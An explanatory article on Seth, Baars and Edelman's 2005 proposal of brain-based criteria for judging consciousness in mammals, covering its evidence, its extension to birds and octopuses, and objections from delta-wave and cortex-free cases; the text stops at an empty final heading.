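# Seth, Baars and Edelman's "Criteria for consciousness in humans and other mammals" (2005)

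## The problem: judging consciousness without speech

*Criteria for consciousness in humans and other mammals*, a 2005 article by Anil Seth, Bernard Baars and David Edelman in the journal *Consciousness and Cognition*, is about how to tell whether an animal is conscious. Scientists usually judge that a person is conscious of something when the person can report it accurately, but Seth and colleagues think this test is hard to extend to other species. They look at the brain instead. While humans are conscious, fast, low-amplitude electrical activity runs widely through the thalamocortical system, which consists of the cerebral cortex, the thalamus (a structure deep in the brain) and the two-way connections between them. Other mammals show the same activity, and Seth and colleagues take this as a sign that consciousness is a major biological adaptation in mammals. They also suggest more than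 a dozen further properties of human consciousness that researchers could test for in other species. Birds, reptiles and octopuses lack the mammalian thalamocortical complex, so their homologies with humans (similarities inherited from a common ancestor) are more distant. Seth and colleagues hope that better predictions will eventually apply to some of these animals too.

Consciousness here means subjective experience. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, an animal is conscious if there is something it is like to be that animal. This differs from what the philosopher Ned Block called "access consciousness", which concerns information a creature can use in reasoning and in controlling its actions. We can at least imagine access without experience, but access may still be evidence of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* compares the two to fever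 and influenza. We can conceive of either without the other, but a doctor who finds a fever still has some evidence of flu.

Gerald Edelman, David's father, drew another distinction that matters for animals, between primary and higher-order consciousness. Zeman (2004), in a review of Edelman's book *Wider than the Sky*, explains that primary consciousness is the perceptual awareness of a present scene, which humans presumably share with many animals. Higher-order consciousness includes awareness of the past, the future and oneself, and Edelman tied it closely to language. A dog may consciously smell rain without having any thoughts about smelling it, and a test that required such thoughts would miss the experience. This is one reason Seth and colleagues resist the common intuition that the best evidence of animal consciousness is something close to language, or an animal's ability to monitor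 its own mental states.

### Accurate report and its limits

In humans, the usual index of consciousness is "accurate, verifiable report", as the psychologist Baars wrote in *On the difficulty of distinguishing between conscious brain functions in humans* (2000). Pressing a button or any other voluntary response can serve in place of a verbal report, but the experimenter must know what the stimulus was and be able to check the answer. For example, on a dark night a person can see a single star, close to the smallest amount of light that physics allows, and tell someone else where it is.

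In *Brain, conscious experience and the observing self*, Baars, Ramsoy and Laureys (2003) gave a working definition of conscious events as brain activities that people can report with high accuracy under the best conditions, with little distraction or delay. They considered replacing the word "conscious" with "accurately reportable", but decided against it because the reports are about experiences that people claim to have. Report is a way of measuring experience, and it can miss experiences that occur.

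An accurate report is good evidence that a person was conscious of the thing reported, but the lack of a report is much weaker evidence that they were not. Baars and colleagues concede that a complete absence of consciousness is inherently difficult to prove, since people report some mental activity even from slow-wave sleep, and a few brain-damaged patients who seem unconscious keep some of the functions of waking life. Infants also cannot describe what they feel. Birch and colleagues (2020) argue that anyone who thinks the lack of speech puts animal consciousness beyond science would, to be consistent, have to say the same about consciousness in infants and minimally conscious patients.

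Some scientists still insist on speech as evidence of consciousness. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls verbal report the gold standard and warns against "nonverbal behavioral guesstimates". His worry is reasonable. He argues that much of what we call a fear response, in people and other mammals, runs on a defensive circuit separate from the mechanisms of conscious experience. If he is right, a rat's freezing at a noise shows that the circuit works but leaves open whether the rat feels afraid.

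Baars thought that some animals can report, and the best evidence comes from monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex. Humans with this damage sometimes have "blindsight", in which they can point to an object, or detect its color or motion, while insisting that they do not see it. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig found that macaques with similar damage could still respond accurately to targets in the blind part of the visual field. They also gave the monkeys a "commentary key", a second response for signaling whether a stimulus in the blind field differed from a blank display in the intact field. The monkeys did not learn to tell the two apart, which Baars took as equivalent to a human patient's denial of seeing anything.

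This is about as close to a spoken report as a monkey can give, though a skeptic can still say that the second response is just another trained discrimination. The method also works only with animals that will learn to use the key. Baars describes the response as metacognitive, a comment on the animal's own performance, so an animal with only primary consciousness might fail the test. In a companion article, *Identifying hallmarks of consciousness in non-mammalian species*, Edelman, Baars and Seth accept that methods based on accurate report become increasingly hard to apply as researchers turn to other animals.

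### The contrastive method

If an animal cannot report its experiences, perhaps researchers can still compare its brain with the brains of those who can. They need to know which brain activity to compare, because most of what a waking human brain does is unconscious. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) trace the standard answer to Baars, who proposed in the 1980s that researchers study pairs of events that are as alike as possible except that one is conscious and the other is not. Any difference in the brain between the two is a candidate for what consciousness adds.

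Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2001), in *Cerebral mechanisms of word masking and unconscious repetition priming*, tested this with written words. They flashed four-letter French nouns for 29 milliseconds. When blank screens came directly before and after a word, people could read it. When patterned shapes replaced the blanks, the same word shown for the same duration became invisible, an effect psychologists call masking. Participants detected 90.2% of the visible words and 0.7% of the masked ones, and reported seeing a word in 0.2% of trials without one. When the experimenters told them that a word was hidden in the sequence and asked them to pick it from two options, participants were right 52.9% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing.

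The masked words still activated the brain, but less than visible words did. In scans of 15 people, the response to masked words in part of the left visual cortex was 19.0% of the response to visible words. It was 8.6% further along, in the left fusiform gyrus, an area that responds to written words, and 5.2% in the left precentral cortex, toward the front of the brain. The researchers detected no response to masked words in the parietal and prefrontal areas that visible words activated. In a second experiment, people classified a visible word faster when the same word had just appeared in masked form, even if one was in capitals and the other in lower case, which showed that the brain can identify a word without the person being aware of it.

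So identifying a word does not require consciousness. The visible words differed in producing stronger and more widespread activity. Dehaene and colleagues called the converging evidence "still inconclusive". Their participants were silently naming the words they saw, so some of the extra activity probably came from the naming, and the experiment could not separate the causes of seeing from its consequences. The caveat about naming matters more for animals than for people, since a species that cannot name things might lack some of this activity for reasons unrelated to experience.

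Researchers can also apply the method to whole states. Baars and colleagues compared waking rest with deep sleep, general anesthesia, epileptic loss of consciousness, and coma or the vegetative state. The unconscious states have very different causes, but all of them showed slow, synchronized brain waves and low activity in frontal and parietal cortex. Every version of the contrast still depends on accurate report, because researchers apply the labels "conscious" and "unconscious" based on what people can or cannot report. But the contrast gives researchers a pattern of brain activity to look for in a creature that reports nothing.

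### Two theories of the spread

Baars explains why conscious activity spreads with global workspace theory. The theory starts from a puzzle that Baars and colleagues (2021) restate in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*. The stream of consciousness is serial and very limited, while the nervous system that produces it has enormous capacity and does most of its work unconsciously and in parallel. The theory treats the brain as a large collection of specialized networks whose contents compete for entry to a "workspace", a fleeting memory with room for one coherent content at a time. The workspace sends the winning content to many other networks, which can then use it for memory, planning or speech. According to the theory, a content is conscious when it is widely available in this way. The idea of a workspace came from artificial intelligence, where programmers had used one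 to let many specialized programs cooperate on a problem.

Baars compares the workspace to a theater, with one actor in the spotlight and a large audience in the dark. Its limited capacity is the easiest feature to look for in animals. Baars points out that a giraffe bending to drink cannot also watch over its young or look out for predators, and that many predators exploit this when they hunt. Such distraction is some evidence of consciousness, since in humans conscious processes compete for a limited capacity and unconscious ones do not. It is weak evidence on its own, because a giraffe with its head down also has a poor view.

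Gerald Edelman's theory reaches a similar conclusion from biology. In 1998 Edelman and Giulio Tononi proposed the "dynamic core", and a later review, *Consciousness and complexity: a consilience of evidence*, summarizes their reasoning. Each experience is integrated, because a scene is experienced as a whole, and differentiated, because it is one of a vast number of experiences the person could have had. The brain process behind it should have both properties. Edelman and Tononi looked for this process in a shifting set of interactions within the thalamocortical system, with neural complexity as their measure. Neural complexity is high when each part of a system can take many states and those states affect the rest. The core is held together by reentry, which Edelman and Gally (2013), in *Reentry*, define as the ongoing two-way exchange of signals along fibers that link brain areas.

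Baars's theory emphasizes a function, making information available, while Edelman's emphasizes a kind of neural process and how it might give experience its character. Yet Edelman, Gally and Baars (2011), in *Biology of Consciousness*, argue that the two theories are closely related, although Baars and Edelman arrived at them independently. The 2005 article came from the same circle of researchers. Baars was working at the Neurosciences Institute in California, which Edelman had founded, and Seth (2014), in *Darwin's neuroscientist*, recalls arriving there in 2001 with a new doctorate and finding a mentor in Edelman. Both theories would lead researchers to look for the widespread thalamocortical activity that Seth and colleagues put first in 2005.

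### Baars's argument of 2000

Baars had already made the general case for mammals in his 2000 paper, which appeared in the journal *Animal Welfare* in 2001 under a blunter title, *There are no Known Differences in Brain Mechanisms of Consciousness*. Baars first sets intelligence aside. Humans and other mammals differ in hundreds of problem-solving abilities, but the paper is about being awake and perceiving things, including pain and pleasure.

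Baars argues that seventy years of research on that narrower question had turned up no fundamental difference between humans and other mammals. Scientists had known since the late 1920s from the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, that this activity is fast and irregular during waking and slow and regular during deep sleep. Baars found no exception among the mammals studied. The anatomy is similar too. Damage to less than a cubic centimeter of the brainstem can abolish waking in both humans and animals, whereas surgeons can remove an entire cerebral hemisphere without causing a coma. All mammals also appear to share the brainstem systems that chemically switch the brain between waking, sleep and dreaming.

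That evidence concerns the state of being awake. For the contents of perception, Baars relies largely on macaques. David Sheinberg and Nikos Logothetis applied the contrastive method to these animals too, showing a different image to each eye so that only one became conscious at a time. According to Baars, more than half the cells in early visual areas followed neither image. In the inferotemporal cortex, where the brain represents whole objects, about 90% of the neurons responded to the conscious image but not the other.

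Nobody has direct access to another person's experience. We infer it from behavior and, if necessary, from the brain. Baars holds that both kinds of evidence are "essentially identical" in other mammals, so to be consistent we must either extend the inference to them or stop making it for other people. He concludes that the burden of proof should lie with those who deny that other mammals have experiences.

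The evidence is uneven, though. The EEG and brainstem findings cover many mammals, but they concern wakefulness. The findings about what an animal perceives come mostly from macaques, which are close relatives of humans, so a skeptic could accept all of them and still doubt that mice are conscious.

### The 2005 journal issue

*Consciousness and Cognition* devoted most of the first issue of its 2005 volume to the neurobiology of animal consciousness. The contents list kept by the Koninklijke Bibliotheek, the Dutch national library, places a memorial to Donald Griffin near the front. Griffin was the zoologist who showed that bats navigate by echolocation and who in the 1970s urged scientists to study animal minds again. Baars follows with an article arguing that subjective experience is probably not limited to humans. The criteria article comes later in the issue, followed by a paper by Seth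 and Baars on Gerald Edelman's theory and the companion article on non-mammals.

Contributors with other starting points included Jaak Panksepp, who wrote at length about core emotional feelings in animals and humans, and Bjorn Merker, who argued that the problems of moving around had favored the evolution of consciousness.

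## The authors' case: brain features shared by mammals

Baars argued in 2000 that no known difference in the brain sets human consciousness apart from that of other mammals. The criteria article asks the question the other way round: which features of the brain accompany consciousness in people, and do other mammals have them too? Boly, Seth and colleagues (2013), in *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals*, a review whose eight authors include all three authors of the 2005 article, describe the approach as treating human data as a "benchmark and reference". The argument has four steps:

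1. Find the features of the brain that accompany consciousness in humans, who can report their experiences, and that fade when consciousness does.
2. Look for the same features in other mammals, and check whether they change in the same way during sleep and anesthesia.
3. Explain the match by common descent. Humans and other mammals have these features because they inherited them from a shared ancestor.
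4. Infer that other mammals probably share the consciousness that goes with these features in humans.

Common descent matters because similar features can also evolve separately, as wings did in birds and insects. Structures that evolved separately may work quite differently, so their similarity is weak evidence that the two animals share anything else. Animals that inherited a structure from a common ancestor usually share much of its wiring and chemistry too. *A unified 3D default space consciousness model combining neurological and physiological processes*, a 2015 review of theories of consciousness, reports Tononi and Gerald Edelman's proposal that sensory consciousness emerged when early mammals, or the mammal-like reptiles before them, evolved larger thalamocortical networks. If they are right, every living mammal had conscious ancestors.

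The fourth step is the easiest to doubt because inherited parts can take on new jobs. The tiny bones of the mammalian middle ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. Similarly, the thalamocortical system might produce experience in humans but do something else in mice. The best reply is that the system also behaves alike in different mammals. Boly and colleagues base the case for mammals on closely homologous brain structures, similar electrical signatures during sleep and anesthesia, and comparable behavior. Even so, they say only that similar mechanisms "might support a level of consciousness across mammalian species in general". These features are evidence of consciousness, but nobody has shown that any of them is sufficient for it.

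*Cephalopod Behavior* (Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues, 2022), a review that David Edelman co-wrote, lists the three brain features in the 2005 article as EEG signatures, the cortex and thalamus, and widespread brain activity.

### Fast, low-amplitude EEG

Scalp electrodes pick up the voltage that large numbers of cortical neurons produce as signals reach them. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, note that scalp recordings reflect only 0.1% of the cortical voltage, so electrodes inside the skull give a much better picture. But the difference between waking and deep sleep is large enough to see in a scalp recording with the naked eye. Much of the waking activity falls between about 20 and 70 cycles per second, while the tall waves of deep sleep are slower than 4.

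The waves in slow-wave sleep are tall because billions of neurons fire and pause together about once a second, so their voltages add up. During waking, neurons fire less in unison and their voltages partly cancel out. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy suggest that the long pauses interrupt the brain's processing, which might explain why slow-wave sleep is the least conscious part of the day.

Dreaming helps test whether EEG is a good sign of consciousness. People in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep respond less to their surroundings than awake people do, yet their EEG looks much like a waking one, and they often report rich experiences when woken. Here the EEG corresponds to experience rather than responsiveness, which is what we would want from a sign of consciousness in animals that cannot speak.

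Slow waves also increase under general anesthesia. Boly and colleagues call this possibly one of the most reliable correlates of losing consciousness under anesthesia, although some epileptic seizures are exceptions to the pattern. But about 26% of people report afterwards that they dreamed while anesthetized. In studies where doctors leave one forearm unparalyzed so that the patient can still move it on command, a median of about 37% of patients respond. Some of the "unconscious" recordings therefore probably come from people who were experiencing something. The same may be true of anesthetized animals, which can't report their experiences afterwards.

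Of the three features, the EEG has the widest support across species, as Baars's survey of mammals had already shown.

### Dependence on the thalamocortical system

Evidence for the second feature comes mainly from brain damage. Injury to the thalamus can abolish consciousness, while injury to one area of the cortex tends to remove one kind of experience. Pennartz and colleagues, in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* (2019), link the loss of visual area MT/V5 to the loss of conscious motion vision, and the loss of area V4 to the loss of color vision.

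The brainstem also contributes to consciousness. In *Evolutionary aspects of self- and world consciousness in vertebrates*, Fabbro, Aglioti and colleagues (2015) distinguish arousal, or being awake, which depends on groups of cells in the brainstem, from awareness, which depends on an intact cortex and thalamus. Patients in a vegetative state, for example, can be awake with their eyes open but show no sign of awareness.

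In such patients the thalamus and the frontal and parietal cortex work poorly, and Boly and colleagues report much the same under general anesthesia. Anesthetics disrupt the connections between the thalamus and frontal and parietal areas but can leave those between the thalamus and basic sensory cortex unchanged. A sound or a touch might then still reach the cortex without the person being aware of it. Electrical stimulation of the thalamus has made some minimally conscious patients more responsive, which suggests that the thalamus contributes to consciousness and doesn't just become less active when consciousness fades.

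All mammals have a thalamus and a cortex with the same basic plan. In monkeys, researchers can test what a small brain region does by injecting a drug that temporarily switches it off. Human patients with spatial neglect lose awareness of one side of space, typically after damage to parietal cortex, nearby temporal cortex or the back of the thalamus. Switching off parts of the parietal cortex in monkeys produces similar symptoms. Boly and colleagues caution that these experiments do not yet distinguish changes in the monkey's awareness from changes in its attention.

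The evidence from rats is harder to interpret. According to Pennartz and colleagues, rats without a working cortex still turn toward things and eat, but they do badly at more complex visual and spatial tasks and easily get trapped on platforms. This suggests that a rat needs its cortex for flexible behavior. It doesn't settle whether a rat needs its cortex to feel anything, and some researchers think it does not.

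### Widespread brain activity

By 2005, perhaps two dozen experiments had found, as Dehaene and colleagues did with masked words, that activity spreads well beyond the sensory cortex only when the person consciously perceives the stimulus. In EEG recordings, the brain's early response to an unseen stimulus is often intact. The most consistent difference between seen and unseen stimuli appears 300 to 500 milliseconds after the stimulus, in a wave called the P3b.

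A newer method tests the spread of brain activity directly. Researchers deliver a magnetic pulse through the skull and use EEG to follow the brain's response. Boly and colleagues report that in awake people the response reaches widely separated areas and stays complex for some time. In deep sleep, under anesthesia and in the vegetative state, it is simpler and more stereotyped. The method is attractive for work on animals because the subject does not have to perceive, understand or do anything.

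Widespread brain activity is not enough for consciousness, though. In some seizures, neurons fire in synchrony over large areas and the person loses consciousness, perhaps because this stops different areas from doing different things. This fits Gerald Edelman and Tononi's view that conscious activity must be differentiated as well as integrated.

Most of the animal evidence on this feature again comes from macaques. Researchers have found neurons whose activity follows what the monkey perceives in frontal and parietal cortex, as well as in higher visual areas. In the thalamus, activity in the pulvinar, which exchanges signals with many cortical areas, changes with perception, but the firing of neurons in the nucleus that passes on signals from the eye does not. So the macaque brain resembles the human brain both in its anatomy and in where activity changes with conscious perception.

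### The additional properties

Ponte and colleagues count 14 of the further properties that Seth and colleagues proposed, which makes 17 criteria with the three brain features.

Kotchoubey (2018), in *Human Consciousness*, gives a different number, crediting the article with "sixteen widely recognized properties of consciousness". That phrase almost certainly comes from another article in the same journal issue, Seth and Baars's *Neural darwinism and consciousness* (2005), which checks Gerald Edelman's theory against "16 widely recognized properties". The criteria article's list overlaps with that one but is meant for judging whether animals are conscious.

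Kotchoubey divides the properties into physiological, psychological and philosophical ones, with thalamocortical loops, facilitated learning and self-attribution as examples. Seth and Baars make do with two groups, physiological and phenomenal, the second being about what experience is like. The three brain features are the physiological part of the list. Most of the other 14, which are known here through Ponte and colleagues' account, are psychological in the sense that they concern what a conscious animal can perceive, learn or do:

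- **Wide range:** Ponte and colleagues give no description, but the name probably refers to the great variety of possible experiences.
- **Informativeness:** conscious perception responds to what is new and tends to ignore what is redundant.
- **Sensory binding:** an animal perceives features such as shape, taste and smell together.
- **Internal consistency:** when two stimuli conflict, only one becomes conscious at a time.
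- **Limited capacity and seriality:** conscious scenes come one after another.
- **Rapid change:** a scene adapts quickly and lasts a few seconds at most.
- **Stability of contents:** what we perceive still seems steady.
- **Facilitation of learning:** conscious perception helps an animal learn, for example about the order of events.
- **Accurate reportability:** an animal can signal what it perceives through some kind of behavior.
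- **Knowing and decision making:** consciousness gives an animal knowledge of the world and of its own states that it can use in making choices.

The remaining four are closer to philosophy:

- **Subjectivity:** experience is a private flow of events, available only to the one who has it.
- **Self-attribution:** experiences seem to belong to an observing self.
- **Focus-fringe structure:** vague feelings, such as familiarity or having a word on the tip of the tongue, surround the things we are clearly aware of.
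- **Allocentricity:** we experience objects as being out in the world, separate from ourselves.

One of these properties, internal consistency, can be used as a test for consciousness. It predicts what Sheinberg and Logothetis found when they showed macaques a different picture to each eye, and their test does not require the monkey to think about its own mind. Subjectivity is much less useful as a test, because a private flow of events is what researchers are trying to detect.

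### From a macaque to an octopus

Macaques clearly have all three brain features. Their EEG is fast when they are awake and slow in deep sleep, their thalamus and cortex are much like ours, and recordings show that what they perceive affects activity across many parts of the brain. These findings support each other because the same inherited system, the thalamus and cortex, produces the EEG and carries the widespread activity.

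An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and Ponte and colleagues cite recordings of fast, irregular electrical activity in cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. We know that such activity goes with consciousness in humans because people tell us what they experienced, and we extend this to macaques because they inherited the same system. Neither reason applies to octopuses, so the similarity in the recordings could be a coincidence or a general property of large, busy nervous systems.

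The second feature is harder to find in an octopus, which has no cortex or thalamus. Ponte and colleagues propose functional analogs, meaning parts that do a similar job without a shared origin. The lower part of the octopus brain relays signals from the body, somewhat as the thalamus does, and the frontal and vertical lobes combine them, somewhat as the cortex does. This may well be right, but it requires a different argument from the one for mammals. Researchers can identify a macaque's cortex by its ancestry and anatomy without first deciding what the cortex does to produce experience. To call an octopus lobe a relevant analog, they have to know which of the cortex's many jobs consciousness depends on. That requires a theory of consciousness, and Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that a leading one, global workspace theory, was designed around the mammalian brain.

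For widespread activity, they cite the same electrical recordings. The macaque evidence is stronger because it comes from comparing what the animal perceives with what it does not. Another problem is that about two thirds of an octopus's neurons lie outside its central brain, and its arms can act with some independence. The philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante has argued that octopus consciousness may therefore be less unified than ours and more like a community of minds. If so, activity that spreads through one central brain might be the wrong thing to look for. Ponte and colleagues think the idea of a single unified field of experience is too simple to apply to species with such different bodies.

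Behavior does not settle whether octopuses are conscious either. They learn well by sight and touch and adapt to new situations, but Ponte and colleagues point out that advanced cognition can occur without conscious experience even in humans. They conclude that the octopus is a good animal in which to study the question, not that it is conscious.

### Birds and other non-mammals

Birds fall between the two cases. They also lack a layered cortex like ours, but as vertebrates they share much more of their brain's ancestry with us than octopuses do. In the 2005 companion article, Edelman and colleagues asked whether researchers could establish necessary conditions for consciousness in animals as different as birds and cephalopods. They recommended looking for homologous anatomy and physiological signs of conscious states, and finding creative ways to bring out behavior consistent with consciousness.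 They judged the case for birds strong and left the case for cephalopods open.

Boly and colleagues reached similar conclusions eight years later and gave more reasons. Many elements of the brain structures that seem critical to consciousness in mammals are older than mammals, and birds have them too. Birds also show electrical patterns resembling those of mammalian sleep, and crows and their relatives are good at learning and remembering. They consider it plausible that bird consciousness can be studied rigorously in the near future, and hope the same for reptiles, amphibians and even fish.

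A strict search for matching anatomy could miss shared functions. The hippocampus, which is involved in memory, does similar work in birds and mammals although its anatomy and physiology differ greatly, according to the 2015 review of theories. The evidence from birds has since improved. *The conscious crow* (2021) reports that Stacho and colleagues found layers and columns resembling those of the mammalian cortex in the sensory areas of bird brains. Recordings also link activity in a region called the nidopallium caudolaterale to what a bird reports perceiving, according to *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (2025). These recordings are closer to the macaque evidence than anything available for the octopus, because they tie brain activity to the animal's own report.

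In *Conscious birds*, Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025) judge that the findings do not yet allow a strong conclusion, although bird brains seem to meet the requirements of two major theories of consciousness. This is more cautious than the 2005 judgment, despite twenty more years of favorable evidence. The two judgments may be closer than they sound, since there can be a strong case for taking bird consciousness seriously without proof of it.

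Boly and colleagues say that researchers have detailed maps of neural connections for only a few invertebrate species. They mention the rich behavior of jumping spiders and cephalopods, but call it "very much an open question" whether conscious processes are involved. The 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness went further, stating that all mammals and birds and many other creatures, "including octopuses", have neurological substrates complex enough to support conscious experience, as quoted by Birch and colleagues. Shared ancestry can support that statement for mammals, but applying it to octopuses requires deciding what kind of complexity is enough.

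## Objections to the criteria, and replies

Kotchoubey and Gutfreund both criticize the 2005 article by name. Kotchoubey objects to its list of properties, and Gutfreund (2018), in *The Mind-Evolution Problem*, objects to taking criteria from humans. Seth and colleagues also assume, like much of neuroscience, that slow brain waves indicate unconsciousness and that consciousness depends on the cortex. Two other objections concern these assumptions.

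### The list itself

Kotchoubey agrees that a good theory of consciousness should explain the known properties of consciousness, but he disagrees with the choice of properties on the list. He doubts that the involvement of the thalamocortical core and "widespread brain effects" are independent items, and he thinks "fleetingness" and "stability" may contradict each other. He argues that sensory binding makes sense only within a hypothesis that is logically inconsistent and unsupported by evidence. The list also leaves out intentionality, the property of being about something, as a thought can be about a banana. His labels seem to come from the related list of 16 items, but the criteria article has close counterparts to those he attacks.

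The weakest objection is that the criteria contradict each other by calling conscious scenes fleeting and their contents stable. Both are true when you look around a room, because your view changes several times a second while the furniture seems to stay where it is.

Overlap between the criteria is a bigger problem, at least for anyone who wants to judge an animal by counting how many it meets. An animal with a working thalamocortical system will probably also have widespread brain activity. Kotchoubey's own theory suggests another overlap. He regards consciousness as a kind of behavior, in which we rehearse actions before performing them. Complex behavior happens one action at a time, since a cat does not hunt and wash at once, and an animal cannot turn left and right together. If he is right, limited capacity and internal consistency both follow from the limits on what a body can do at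 one time. Meeting all 17 criteria would then provide far fewer than 17 independent pieces of evidence.

People see a blue box rather than separate blueness and boxness, even though scientists dispute how the brain joins these features together, a process called binding. Gutfreund raises a harder problem. We see an apple as a whole when we are conscious of it, but the brain may also bind features in unconscious perception. If so, finding binding in an animal would be weak evidence that it is conscious.

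Kotchoubey is right that the criteria leave out intentionality, but adding it might not help distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones. In the masking experiment by Dehaene and colleagues, people's brains identified words they did not see, so unconscious states can arguably also be about things. Kotchoubey asks for more than this, defining human awareness as the ability to experience one's own internal states as being about external objects. But that ability goes beyond the primary consciousness that Seth and colleagues were looking for in animals.

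### Slow waves in conscious people

The first of the three brain features is a fast, low-amplitude EEG. *Consciousness Among Delta Waves*, by Frohlich, Toker and Monti, collects cases of people who were awake and conscious while their EEG showed delta waves, the slow, high-amplitude waves (tens to hundreds of microvolts) typical of deep sleep.

The clearest cases are children with Angelman syndrome, a rare disorder that causes intellectual disability and seizures. These children engage with other people and imitate new actions as much as typically developing children do. Yet their waking EEG has more than 11 times the power of other children's at 2.8 cycles per second.

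Other cases come from surgery and epilepsy. In a study of 90 patients under the anesthetic propofol, three squeezed a researcher's hand on command while large delta waves appeared at the front of the head. In 18 adults with epilepsy who had electrodes inside their skulls, an average of 10.5% of recording sites had large delta waves while the patients were awake, and the waves usually lasted for days. Only 5% of the sites with these waves lay over the area where the patient's seizures began, so the seizures' source does not explain the waves. One girl, whom doctors followed from the age of eight, had such waves for nine years with no change in her behavior.

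Some of the older evidence is less convincing. A 1957 study of liver disease found large delta waves in 21 of 157 recordings, but more than half of those 21 came from patients in advanced confusion, and the researchers did not explicitly say the patients were awake.

Someone might be conscious during waves that normally reflect silent neurons because only patches of cortex fall silent while the rest stays active. Frohlich and colleagues compare the EEG to the sound of a sports arena, where a chanting crowd can drown out thousands of separate conversations. A few synchronized sources could likewise hide the varied activity that consciousness depends on. In Angelman syndrome, the waves might instead be tall because neurons have fewer of the small spines that receive signals, which could make each cell's voltage changes larger.

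If the waves hide varied activity, measuring that variety should work better than measuring the waves' height. Lempel-Ziv complexity measures how hard a signal is to compress, so a repetitive signal scores low. In children with Angelman syndrome, large delta waves are present during both waking and sleep, but complexity falls clearly during sleep. The perturbational complexity index measures the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. In one study of 150 people, it separated the responsive from the unresponsive with 100% accuracy. Complexity measured without a pulse has also reached 91% to 100% accuracy, but in studies of only 27 and 7 people.

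The wider evidence also favors measures of complexity. *Consciousness and complexity* covers 182 studies, and every study that compared conscious with unconscious states found higher complexity in the conscious ones. Other measures have tracked consciousness less reliably. The P3b wave often fails to appear in brain-damaged patients who are conscious, and the brain's energy use falls in deep sleep but rises in generalized seizures, although people lose consciousness in both.

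However, the review left out studies done only on animals. Animals are harder to assess because they cannot report whether they are conscious. In one experiment, for example, researchers chemically stimulated the parietal cortex of anesthetized rats. The complexity of the rats' brain activity returned to waking levels, but they did not start moving. Perhaps complexity can be high without consciousness, or perhaps the rats were conscious but motionless, as dreaming people are.

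In *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* (2025), Ping, Guan and colleagues still associate large delta waves with loss of consciousness, but suggest that some kinds indicate disconnection from the surroundings instead. They recommend combining several measures, because the results of any single measure often vary between conditions. The location of the waves may also matter. Ping and colleagues cite a study in which strong delta waves at the back of the cortex indicated dreamless sleep, but Frohlich and colleagues point out that a blinded attempt to confirm this failed.

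The exceptions show that a fast, low-amplitude EEG is not necessary for consciousness. They weaken the argument about mammals less, because it relies on a pattern across whole species. But slow waves in a particular animal do not show that it is unconscious.

### Consciousness without a cortex

Bjorn Merker, who had contributed to the 2005 journal issue, made a more radical argument in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007). He proposed that the upper brainstem can support basic consciousness by itself. This region combines information about an animal's surroundings, needs and possible actions, which helps the animal choose what to do. In his view, the cortex makes experience richer but does not create it. He counts most of the thalamus as part of the cortical system, so his argument applies to the thalamocortical system as a whole.

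Merker started from the work of neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who in 1954 summarized 750 epilepsy operations. The patients had only local anesthesia and could talk during surgery. Penfield removed large pieces of cortex without interrupting their consciousness. When the surgeons stimulated the cortex electrically, they sometimes set off seizures by accident, but never the complete electrical pattern of absence epilepsy, in which a person briefly loses consciousness and stares blankly. Penfield and Jasper concluded that these seizures start in a central system below the cortex. The surgery shows that no single removed piece was necessary for consciousness, but it doesn't show that people can be conscious without any cortex, because each patient still had plenty left.

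Children with hydranencephaly, who are born with fluid in place of most of the cortex, provide a more direct test. Doctors routinely classify them as vegetative, but Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined four in 1999 and judged all four to be conscious. Merker joined an online group for their families, read more than 26,000 messages and spent a week with five families. He saw children smile, laugh, cry, respond differently to familiar people and prefer particular toys or tunes. They also had absence seizures, and their parents could tell when a child was "back" from one.

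Most of these children have some cortex left, which might explain their behavior. Merker replies that the surviving cortex doesn't match their abilities. The children generally hear better than they see, although part of the visual cortex often survives and the auditory cortex rarely does. He also cites a girl, described by the neurologist Eduard Gamper in 1926, who smiled although she had no brain tissue above the thalamus. Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, adds a three-year-old whose scans showed no cortex. Her EEG was flat and slow, but she recognized her mother's voice, and a clinician who saw her said she "definitely felt emotions".

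Coppola cites a survey of more than 100 caregivers in which 91% said their child recognized family members, and 91% said the child did not show where a bodily pain was. Parents know their children well, but they also have strong reasons to interpret a smile as recognition.

Perhaps the brainstem took over the cortex's functions because these children never had a cortex. Animal experiments count against this as a full explanation. Rats without a cortex play almost normally, and rats and cats that lose it as adults still show behavior that suggests fear, anger and curiosity. The evidence from monkeys is much weaker. In a 1914 study, seven monkeys survived more than a day after surgeons removed both hemispheres, and only one substantially recovered its functions. Primates may depend on the cortex more than rats do.

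Coenen's *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?* (2007) gives the most direct reply. Coenen accepts that the brainstem is crucial for being awake, but thinks that experience and perception need the thalamocortical system. In another commentary, printed with Merker's article, Francisco Aboitiz and colleagues accept that the midbrain has a primitive kind of consciousness, but doubt that this consciousness could contain recognizable objects. The midbrain's visual cells respond to movement and changes in brightness and are fairly insensitive to what an object is.

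Adults with massive damage to both sides of the cortex usually end up in a vegetative state, which seems to support Coenen. Merker answers that such damage also disrupts the brainstem, which normally receives signals from the cortex. Coppola found that when the whole cortex is destroyed, the cause is usually a poison or a metabolic failure that probably harms other regions too.

Neither side can settle the matter by behavior alone because, as LeDoux warned about the frightened rat, a circuit can produce the signs of an emotion without the feeling. The 2005 article's method cannot settle it either, because it relies on human reports. If the brainstem supports simple experiences that nobody can report, researchers using the method would classify them as unconscious.

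If Merker is right, the case for consciousness in other mammals gets stronger, since they all have an upper brainstem. But the criteria would be too narrow, because the basic features of this system evolved long before the large mammalian cortex and probably exist in fish and reptiles too.

### Humans as the benchmark

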